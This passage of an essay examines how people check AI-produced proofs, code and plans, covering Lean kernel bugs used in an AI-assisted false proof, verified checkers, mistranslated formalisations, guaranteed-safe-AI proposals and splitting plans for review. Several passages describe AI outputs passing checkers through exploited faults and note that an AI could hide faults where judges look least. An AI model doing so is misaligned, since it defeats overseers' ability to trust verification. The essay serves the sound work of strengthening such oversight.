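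On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published the supposed disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura later wrote a post-mortem, much of which skybrian reproduces in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The disproof exploited a different bug in each checker. For certain complicated type definitions, Lean's kernel generates a simpler auxiliary definition. This process could drop part of the original, which the kernel then never checked. Nanoda did check that part, but its old version failed to verify a name elsewhere. The disproof used the part that Lean's kernel skipped to hold an expression that the old nanoda would accept.

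On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it and released a corrected version the same day. Nanoda's developers had repaired the fault in Nanoda a week earlier, so only outdated copies accepted the disproof.

De Moura describes the kernel's fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered it, because Lean would have caught the error before the definition reached the kernel. The disproof used a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. He concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a separate fault in each of two programs, but that people must keep both up to date.

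It is not clear how the AI came to combine the two faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

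Patrick Hulin found another kernel fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, according to release notes from Lean (2026). The notes for a later version of Lean (2026) report that in September the developers closed three more routes to a proof of `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. Nanoda had accepted a false proof that used one of them. That makes five faults repaired in under two months. All of them required deliberately constructed input, so they threaten people who check proofs from untrusted sources much more than mathematicians who check their own work. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

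These faults matter for the Riemann proof because its archive compiles under Lean 4.33.1, and the September repairs came in Lean 4.34.0. The kernel that checked its files one by one may therefore still have had the last three faults. Maier also reports that some of the archive's code skips Lean's usual earlier checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. The Collatz disproof also skipped those checks. There are innocent reasons to write code this way, such as speed, and nothing suggests that the Riemann proof exploits a fault. Still, a single check by that kernel would have been too little evidence for a 17-million-line proof from an AI.

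### Checkers that come with a proof

One response to the faults was to build more checkers. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena. The developers also revised Lean's logic to make a checker easier to write. But having 36 checkers doesn't rule out a false proof that would get past all of them, and some do share faults. Lean4lean had the July fault too, because Carneiro had ported the affected part from Lean's kernel.

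Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, which comes with a proof that it will never accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro has been working towards one for years with lean4lean. He wrote it in Lean so he could state and prove theorems about it in the same language, and it runs only 20–50% slower than Lean's kernel. When the faults appeared in July, he had not finished the underlying theory.

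Breitner first tried something less ambitious. He asked Claude for a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it went. This would guarantee every proof the checker accepted, though it would prove nothing about the checker in general.

The justification interprets each Lean type as a set and each term as an object that may belong to it. Let [e] be what the expression e stands for in set theory. Whenever the checker concluded that e had type t, it also had to prove that

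[e] ∈ [t].

Whenever the checker replaced e with a simpler expression e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′]. The statement `False` corresponds to the empty set. If the checker accepted a term e as a proof of `False`, it would also have proved that [e] belongs to a set with no members, which is possible only if set theory is inconsistent.

The prototype could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proving made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. He then created con-leche, a verified checker. Its developers do most of the justification once, in a proof about the checker, instead of repeating it for every theorem. Con-leche was the fastest checker on the Riemann export by a wide margin, so this kind of guarantee doesn't have to make checking slow.

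The communities' statement says that con-leche and con-ron cannot accept a false proof "relative to set theory", which means that the guarantee assumes set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so a proof that Lean's logic never leads to a contradiction has to assume something that Lean can't prove. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory remains consistent when infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" are added, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist.

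Nobody can check this assumption with another program, so the mathematical side of the regress ends with experience. Mathematicians accept set theory because they have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction, and they have not found one in their long study of the larger infinities either.

If Lean's kernel checks the proof about con-leche, a fault in the kernel could hide a fault in con-leche. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but an AI could try to make it happen deliberately, so it is worth checking the proof with other programs too.

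The proof also covers only con-leche as written. Running it relies on a compiler, Lean's runtime and the computer itself. One of the September faults was in the runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. Con-leche is a Lean program, and its proof does not protect against such a fault. Kernels that do not use the runtime were unaffected, so there is good reason to keep running a checker such as nanoda, even though it has no proof of its own.

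People therefore stop checking the checkers when they reach a short claim about con-leche that they can read, an assumption about set theory that mathematicians already make, and hardware and compilers that they can change between runs. A false proof could still get through, but it would have to exploit faults in several different systems from inside a data file that contains no executable code.

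### What people still had to judge

No program could check that Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it. The definition fits on one line, but it depends on the definitions of the zeta function, the complex numbers and much else. The export of the five statements contains 51,692 declarations, about 3.5% as many as the export of the full proof. Nobody needed to read all 51,692, because many are basic parts of Mathlib that other proofs have used for years. Maier reports that volunteers read the relevant definitions and found that they give the classical hypothesis.

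There was also a way to rely less on that reading. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n),

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,878. The inequality does not mention the zeta function or complex numbers, so a reader can judge its formal version with far fewer definitions. Somebody combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to derive the inequality, and Maier reports that this result passed a full comparator run. If Mathlib's definition had accidentally said something much weaker than the Riemann Hypothesis, it's unlikely that anyone could have derived the inequality from it.

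People also had to judge how far the result extends. Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis as well. Some mathematicians use that name for a claim about much broader families of functions, but the formal theorems that the checkers confirmed cover only Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in arithmetic progressions.

Then they had to decide how much checking was enough. Buzzard's questions helped because he asked them before anyone had this proof to defend or attack. Zhang and colleagues similarly require a person to set the standard of evidence in advance. But Buzzard's questions do not specify how many kernels must accept a proof, how recent the kernels must be or whether to wait for a slow one. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence after a day, while Buzzard was waiting for comparator and the Clay Institute's rules call for at least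 two years. They were deciding different things. A prize committee can wait, and it wants to know both whether the theorem is true and whether other mathematicians have accepted the work.

Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis long before Lean existed, and people with no stake in Alpöge's proof had written that statement in Lean before he found the proof. The grid engineers would have to write a new statement about loads, ratings and weather, perhaps with help from the AI whose software they are trying to check.

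## From a proved statement to a plan in the world

Before the grid engineers can have anything proved, someone has to turn what they want into an exact statement, and increasingly an AI does this. In autoformalisation, an AI translates ordinary mathematical language into a formal language such as Lean. A translation is faithful if the formal version means the same as the original. Even in mathematics, where every term has a definition, it is easy to correctly prove something other than what people wanted to know. This mistake is easier to make with software, which runs on a real machine, and easiest with a plan for a whole region, which also depends on people and weather.

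### A wrong proof with a correct translation

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example that a reader can check by hand. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. This is true, but the proof they started from is wrong. It factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while the wrong factorisation gives −1.

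They gave the wrong proof to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. This is good evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the original argument was sound. Someone who wanted to check that argument may well believe that Lean has confirmed it.

The usual procedure for autoformalisation makes this likely. The AI writes a formal proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the formal proof's reasoning with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the AI can get a proof accepted only by using a different argument.

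### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The same thing can happen in research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the paper's result is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI released the 166-page paper along with a Lean version.

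Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper is about undoing a derivative. It starts with a smooth function F, with average value zero, on a square whose opposite edges are joined. N⁻¹F is the function, also with average zero, whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For each whole number m, the two versions are:

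- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. The paper needs m + 4 derivatives of the input to control m derivatives of the output, and the Lean version needs m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a difference between the two proofs. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most about |k|^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this by |k|^m, and undoing the derivative can multiply it by |k| once more, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions, these terms have a finite sum, so m + 4 derivatives are enough for the paper's proof. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary estimate that uses |k|^−4 instead, so it needs one more derivative.

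This difference may be minor. The second mismatch is larger and concerns a limit on how much the pressure contributes near the edge of a large region. The paper's limit uses one measure of the flow's speed, while the Lean version also uses a measure of how sharply the speed changes. Neither limit can simply replace the other. The paper relies on a published theorem for one step, and the Lean proof avoids that theorem by taking another route.

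Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but conclude that its argument still needs the same peer review as any other. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and told reporters that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

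That reply is reasonable for the theorem. OpenAI's repository describes the Lean files as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, and the main result is the same in both. But it leaves the paper's reasoning without the support readers thought it had, and mathematicians read the paper, not the code, to find out why the theorem is true. The paper was already hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that it "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

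The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to find the mismatch, Deutschlandfunk Nova reports. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about this lemma, it described the discrepancy in less than four minutes. They had told it where to look and what they suspected, so the result is weak evidence of how well an AI would find such mismatches by itself. But it suggests that people could use AI to check a translation once they think to ask.

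Suppose the AI gives the grid engineers a clear design document along with a proof about the code, but the document doesn't match the code. The mismatch may not matter if they approve the software because of the theorem. But if they approve it because they followed the reasoning in the document, they have checked a different design from the one that will be installed.

### A true theorem that answers another question

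The Navier–Stokes result also shows that a theorem can satisfy the official wording of a problem and miss what most people cared about. OpenAI's proof applies an outside force to the fluid. The prize's wording permits this, but mathematicians are more interested in whether a fluid can break down without one, according to *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, published in *Scientific American* in September, had already raised the same issue and described the use of a "controversial loophole".

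On 20 November, the day of the Riemann release, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a breakdown without an outside force. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern particle physics. OpenAI said its work included a proof that the pure form of the theory exists, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. A hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the result is a "weak existence" proof. The official problem description excludes such proofs unless they also establish further properties of the theory. If the objection is right, a proof checker could not have caught the problem, because the problem is which theorem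 OpenAI chose to prove.

### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that there is a limit to what any translator can do. Their argument starts with a textbook author who has a numbered list of polynomial equations. For equation number e, the author defines nₑ as the smallest whole number n for which the equation

pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in whole numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

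The remark is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without one, so nₑ and r do not exist and the remark refers to nothing. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark.

The theorem is that no program can make this decision correctly for every e, provided the equations have at least nine unknowns. Even a program given the answers to the halting problem could not do it. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed that no program can solve it in general. The researchers add further conditions of the form "for every" and "there is" to produce versions at every level of a standard hierarchy of unsolvable problems. This is what they mean when they call faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem".

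The result applies to a translator that must handle every text, must always either translate or refuse, and must never be wrong. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell", asks the author to prove that nₑ exists, or adds this as an assumption where readers can see it. Mathematicians also tend to show that a number exists before they use it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an error in any particular paper, and it does not predict how often errors occur. The same limit applies to human translators who work by following rules.

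How a bad translation gets past Lean is more relevant to ordinary work. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. But the operation in Lean's library for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI that uses this operation gets nₑ = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark about r.

Default values like this are convenient, and experienced users know about them, but they can make an empty claim look substantial. Suppose the grid engineers ask for a proof that the highest load in a set of test records is below the limit. If the formal definition gives an empty set a maximum of 0, the AI can prove the claim even when there are no test records.

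### When the statement itself is wrong

In the cubic and Navier–Stokes examples, the main theorem was right and only the argument or an intermediate result had changed. Errors in the definitions and theorem statements are more serious because they affect what the verdict means.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 verified declarations and 500,000 lines of code. Members of the Lean community soon disputed this, in a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote. Meta's paper reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error, so he put the accurate share at 0%. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry folder, where the reported share was about 60%, and found that the completed part seemed to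 be exactly what Lean's library already contained.

These are individual readers' judgements of parts of the project, so they do not give an error rate for all 26 books. Still, the gap between 56% and 0% is alarming because Meta had tried to prevent it by having its system check whether translations were faithful. Other AIs did most of that checking. As with the AI judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, an additional AI is only useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

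Human experts caught the errors here because they knew the textbook mathematics and could see that the formal statement differed from the book. If they were checking a new specification for grid software, they would have no existing text to compare it with.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

Proving that a program meets its specification means showing that, for every input and every state the program can reach, it does only what the specification allows.

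The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the program that shares out memory and processor time and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) In 2009, a research team in Australia completed a proof that seL4's code meets its specification, which describes what the kernel should do in response to each request but leaves out most details of how. The proof establishes refinement, meaning that every behaviour of the code corresponds to a behaviour the specification permits. If the specification never lets one program write to another's memory without permission, the code never does either.

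The original proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written assembly code worked correctly. It also did not cover how long operations take, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret from timing. The team stated these limits, and later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

Verifying the small seL4 kernel took a huge amount of work. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its refinement proofs have about 165,000 lines, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code (Donaldson, 2026). When the team added one new feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year (Donaldson, 2026). A study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of its statement, so doubling the statement would make the proof four times as long.

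According to Donaldson, CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has 42,000 lines. About 6,000 are the compiler, 32,000 are the proof that it is correct, and the other 4,000 define what programs mean in each of the languages involved. Someone who trusts the proof checker can skip the compiler and the proof, but still has to read the definitions of the input and output languages, because "correct" means that the program behaves the same way in both.

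### AI-written code and AI-written specifications

AI has made the proofs much less work to produce. Donaldson regards the leading models of late 2025 as a large and sudden improvement. With help from AI, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He also expects AI to help repair proofs after a program changes, which took a lot of work for seL4. He is more doubtful about fully automatic methods that explore every state a program can reach, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components, and even a capable language model cannot reduce that number.

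In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models could write a program and a proof from a formal specification. They collected more than 12,000 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus hand much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model had to supply more of it. The tasks also differed between languages, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

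Writing the specification is a separate skill. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, giving them one attempt at each. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the general-purpose models in the first version of the study, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks. It wrote a specification that accepted every right answer and no wrong ones for 51.0%, and it completed a proof for only 3.6%.

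These results come from models that are now more than a year old, and the proof figure in particular is out of date. The Navier–Stokes formalisation, which OpenAI says took about 17 hours, would have been far beyond o4-mini. Specifications may not have improved as quickly. An AI can practise proofs against a checker that gives immediate feedback, but no such checker exists for specifications, because whether one is right depends on what somebody wanted. The dispute over Meta's textbooks in 2026 suggests that the problem persisted after the models of 2025.

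Donaldson advises particular care before letting an AI write both the specification and the proof, because the checker catches mistakes only in the proof. He recommends that people review specifications closely and test them, for instance by running them on many random cases.

A quick way to test a specification is to look for an absurd program that meets it. For example, if the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

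The grid engineers' rule has the same fault. They asked that no line carry more than its rated load, and software that disconnects every customer obeys this perfectly. A better specification has two parts. For every set of sensor readings r within the stated ranges, and for every line ℓ in service:

1. flow(ℓ, r, order(r)) ≤ limit(ℓ)
2. if any permitted order keeps all lines within their limits and all customers connected, then order(r) keeps all customers connected.

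Here order(r) is the switching order the software gives in response to the readings, and flow calculates the resulting load on a line from the standard equations for electrical networks. An AI could probably prove this. People would have to check that the equations suit this network, that the table of limits is right for the season and that the stated ranges are wide enough, but they would not have to predict anything.

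The plan that comes with the software might include a different kind of promise, such as a less than 1% chance that any hospital in the region will lose power for more than an hour next winter. No proof about the code can establish this. It depends on how cold the winter is, how many people switch on electric heaters at once and whether repair crews can get through the snow. It also depends on whether the control-room staff override the software when it does something they don't understand.

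### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs to promises like this. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made an early case for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that people should run powerful AI only on systems that provably meet human-specified requirements. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works, provided it produces code with a proof that ordinary software can check. They wanted to build the same condition into hardware, with chips that run a program only if it comes with the required proof. The idea is appealing because even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible.

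Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed this into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

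The certificate need not be a proof that nothing can go wrong. It can be an upper limit on the probability of failure. The framework also leaves room for uncertainty about the model itself, so the verifier can work with a whole set of possible models. If W is that set, π is the plan and φ is the safety specification, then the aim is to show that

for every w in W, the probability under w that π violates φ is at most ε.

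For the hospital promise, φ is that no hospital loses power for more than an hour, and ε is 1%. Each w in W describes one way the winter might go, with probabilities for storms, demand, equipment failures and staff behaviour. The engineers might include every pattern of temperatures down to −20°C and every level of demand up to a fifth above the record. They need the real winter to be close enough to one w in W, but they don't have to know which one.

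If the set W is too small, the real winter may fall outside it, and the certificate will then guarantee nothing. But as W grows, fewer plans pass. If it includes a storm that brings down every line into a city, no switching software will keep the hospitals supplied, and the verifier will correctly reject every plan. The loss of competitiveness then returns, this time because the models are too cautious.

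### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proposals of this kind promise far more than they could deliver. He pointed out that proofs are about symbols, and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For most of the dangers that worry people about AI, he argued, nobody has an accurate enough description. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a model of the human body far beyond present biology.

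He adds that even perfect equations would not be enough, because a prediction also needs accurate data on the starting conditions, and most of that data can't be obtained for a city or a living body. He did not expect advances in AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to help. Finally, a proof about a physical device is harder for other people to check than a proof about a program. Anyone can run a proof checker on a file, but somebody has to inspect a machine to know that it matches its description, and inspect it again later in case someone has tampered with it.

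Supporters accept part of this. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the proposal does not promise certainty about the world. Its guarantees are relative to a model, and it states its assumptions so that people can examine them. Engineers already work in much this way when they design a bridge. They don't model every molecule, because a crude model with a generous safety margin is enough. A monitor can also watch for signs that the model is failing and hand control to a simpler system. On the grid, the software might return to the old control system if the temperature falls below −20°C.

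The bridge is a good answer to the claim that useful guarantees need a perfect model. But bridges are built to be predictable, and the loads on them don't change in response to the engineer's calculations. People do change their behavior in response to what they're told, so if customers hear that the new software has made blackouts rare, more of them may give up their backup generators. A fallback also needs to be safe. A robot can often just stop, but shutting down a power grid in a cold snap would cause the disaster the plan was supposed to prevent.

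A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the model. Let δ be the probability that the real world falls outside W. Nothing is known about the plan in that case, so the most that anyone can say about the overall probability of failure is that it is no higher than

(1 − δ)·ε + δ.

If ε is 1% and δ is 10%, the limit is 10.9%. A better verifier that reduced ε to 0.01% would only lower the limit to about 10%. To do much better, the engineers have to reduce δ. They can't get the value of δ from a proof, so they have to estimate it from past winters, the record of similar models and their own judgement.

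An AI that searches thousands of plans for the one that does best in a model will tend to find plans that exploit the model's mistakes, just as reinforcement learning finds mistakes in a score. The right δ is therefore higher for such a plan than for one the engineers drew up themselves. If the AI also wrote the model, the engineers need to be able to read it, but a model of a whole region may be as hard to follow as the strategy it is supposed to help them check.

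Dickson's objections are therefore strongest against the broadest plans, and matter much less where people can choose a narrow barrier and prove something about it. For example, a laboratory can require its DNA synthesiser to refuse any order that lacks a valid authorisation, and it doesn't need a model of the human body to do so. It would still have to decide which orders to authorise and keep people from tampering with the machine.

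### What ARIA has funded

The main public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan followed the 2024 framework. Researchers would create a language for world models and specifications, use AI to help write models and proofs, and try the results in areas such as energy networks. An AI "gatekeeper" would let another AI's decisions through only if they came with a suitable certificate.

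Donaldson describes a call for work on cybersecurity that the programme issued in May 2026. The programme asked teams to use AI to build security-critical software, good enough for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. The reasoning is that formal methods used to be too slow and needed too much expertise, that AI can now do much of the work, and that, in the call's words, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

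Donaldson's project, Keystone, is one of those funded. Teams at Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL aim to build verified software for running large language models on servers. Faults in such software could cut off service to everyone who depends on it, or leak one customer's data to another whose queries run on the same chip. The project's specification is unusually clean because a language model's next output is a well-defined mathematical function of its internal numbers and the preceding text. The fast, complicated software must compute the same function as a slow, simple version.

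Such a proof would be valuable, but it would need hardly any model of the outside world. It would establish that the servers run a language model correctly, and it would be just as valid if the model's answers were useless or dangerous. The call therefore builds on the part of the 2024 proposal that already had the most evidence, from seL4 and CompCert. It does not test whether anyone can write a world model that covers a region's weather and people but is still short enough for the engineers to check.

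## Splitting a strategy into parts small enough to check

Even with a proof about line loads, the grid engineers would still have to judge most of the plan, including the staff, the repair crews and the staged installation. Decomposition is a way to check a plan too large for any one person. People split a question into smaller ones, give each to somebody who sees only that part, and combine the answers.

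Suppose the engineers are deciding whether to install the software at all 40 substations in the region. They might ask whether it works with the equipment at each site, whether staff can switch back to the old system, and whether crews can finish before winter. They keep splitting these questions until one engineer can answer each in an hour. Then they work back up, and at each level someone takes the answers from below as given and decides what follows from them.

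*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI like this, called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by putting sub-questions to several copies of the current AI and combining their answers. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and the person then uses copies of the improved AI on harder questions. The AI starts by answering at random, so at first it learns only what the person can answer alone. If all goes well, it ends up approximating a huge team of copies of that person. Hubinger points out that this will match other kinds of AI only if people can always break a hard task into easier ones, which may not be possible for tasks that need a flash of insight.

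Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the AI had to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle k times. A question about 2k shuffles splits into two questions about k shuffles. A short program did the splitting in place of a person, and the AI learned from tens of thousands of splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. The researchers say these experiments give no evidence about whether people can split real questions.

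Iterated amplification also discards the parts. The trained AI answers in a single step, possibly using a different method from the one the person used. To meet the checkability requirement, the engineers would have to keep the parts and have people judge them. The research organisation Ought (2020) studied this kind of checking as part of its work on factored cognition, which means dividing mental work into small, separate pieces.

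### How errors add up

If a plan has 100 parts and each judgement is 99% reliable, the chance that all 100 judgements are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 95% chance of getting all 100 right, each judgement must be 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95%, reliable, which allows only about one mistake in 2,000 judgements.

If the engineers approve a plan only when every part passes, the main risk with a long plan is that they will reject a good strategy. If judges wrongly fail 1% of sound parts, the engineers will turn down 63% of completely sound plans with 100 parts. A plan with one bad part gets through only if the judge of that part misses the fault, and adding more sound parts does not make this more likely.

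But judges can be reliable on average and still be unreliable on one part. Judges who are right 99.5% of the time on 99 parts and 50% of the time on the other one still average 99%. If an AI has learned what gets approved, its faults will tend to end up in the part that judges check least reliably.

Splitting also leaves less time for each part. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a person doing one large check could meet the error targets by getting it right 95% of the time. When five small checks replaced it, she had to get each one right 98.9% of the time, with a fifth of the effort for each. Splitting is worth it only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole.

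### Repeated judgements and overlapping parts

The engineers can ask several people about each part. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a simple voting rule, which is to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If there are two possible answers and each judgement is independently right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

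p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.99 and k = 2, this is about 99.99%, which raises the chance of getting all 100 parts right from 37% to 99%. Each part needs only slightly more than two judgements on average.

Meyerson and colleagues tried the rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. With a required lead of three votes, the system finished the puzzle without an error.

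This is impressive evidence that voting can keep a very long task on track. However, the researchers supplied both the strategy and the split, and the strategy determines the right move in every position. The grid engineers have to find their own split, and reasonable people may disagree about the parts.

Voting also lowers accuracy on any part that most judges get wrong. If only 40% of judges get a part right, the right answer wins 31% of the time when the winner must lead by two votes, and 16% when it must lead by four. Even in the puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. Some moves drew far more wrong answers than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

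A person and an AI judging the same part should catch more mistakes between them than two equally accurate AIs, because their errors are less correlated. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people with two AI models on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. People's errors correlated with a model's at about 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated at 0.60.

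The parts can also overlap. If one engineer reviews substations 1 to 5 and another reviews 6 to 10, nobody checks how 5 and 6 work together. If the second engineer starts at 4 instead, she sees both. The two engineers also see the shared substations alongside different ones, so they may be less likely to make the same mistake than two people reading identical pages. They will still make the same mistake if they both rely on an incorrect table of winter line ratings.

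### Tests with people

Ought ran an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. In both cases, the expert argued for the claim using a few sub-claims supported by short quotations. A second expert then added quotations that counted against the argument.

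The judges had not read the review. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim, assumed that all the sub-claims were true and judged whether it followed from them. An argument passed only if every step did. The 49 arguments had about four steps each, and an average of seven or eight people judged each step.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full argument divided among judges, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so 91% of the claims it accepted were true. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Under another plausible rule for combining their estimates, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The experiment therefore shows that judges who each see one step can detect some bad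 arguments, but it doesn't establish a reliable error rate.

Ought also examined nine false claims that the judges had accepted. In eight cases, the judges had not noticed that some evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims showed that the film was political and that he was excited about its spread, but he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out the missing evidence, because experts could object only by quoting the review, and no quotation shows that something is absent.

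In another case, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that a film's activists were in high school, but other parts of the review made clear that they were immature adults. More votes would probably not have fixed this mistake, since every judge lacked the same context.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI had already applied decomposition to whole novels in 2021, using GPT-3. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes a program that cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the book. People trained the model by comparing alternative summaries of the same text, and they needed to read only what the model had been given at that step. Collecting these judgements from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

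The researchers then tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020, and raters who had read the books in full scored the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than those from any single step, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next.

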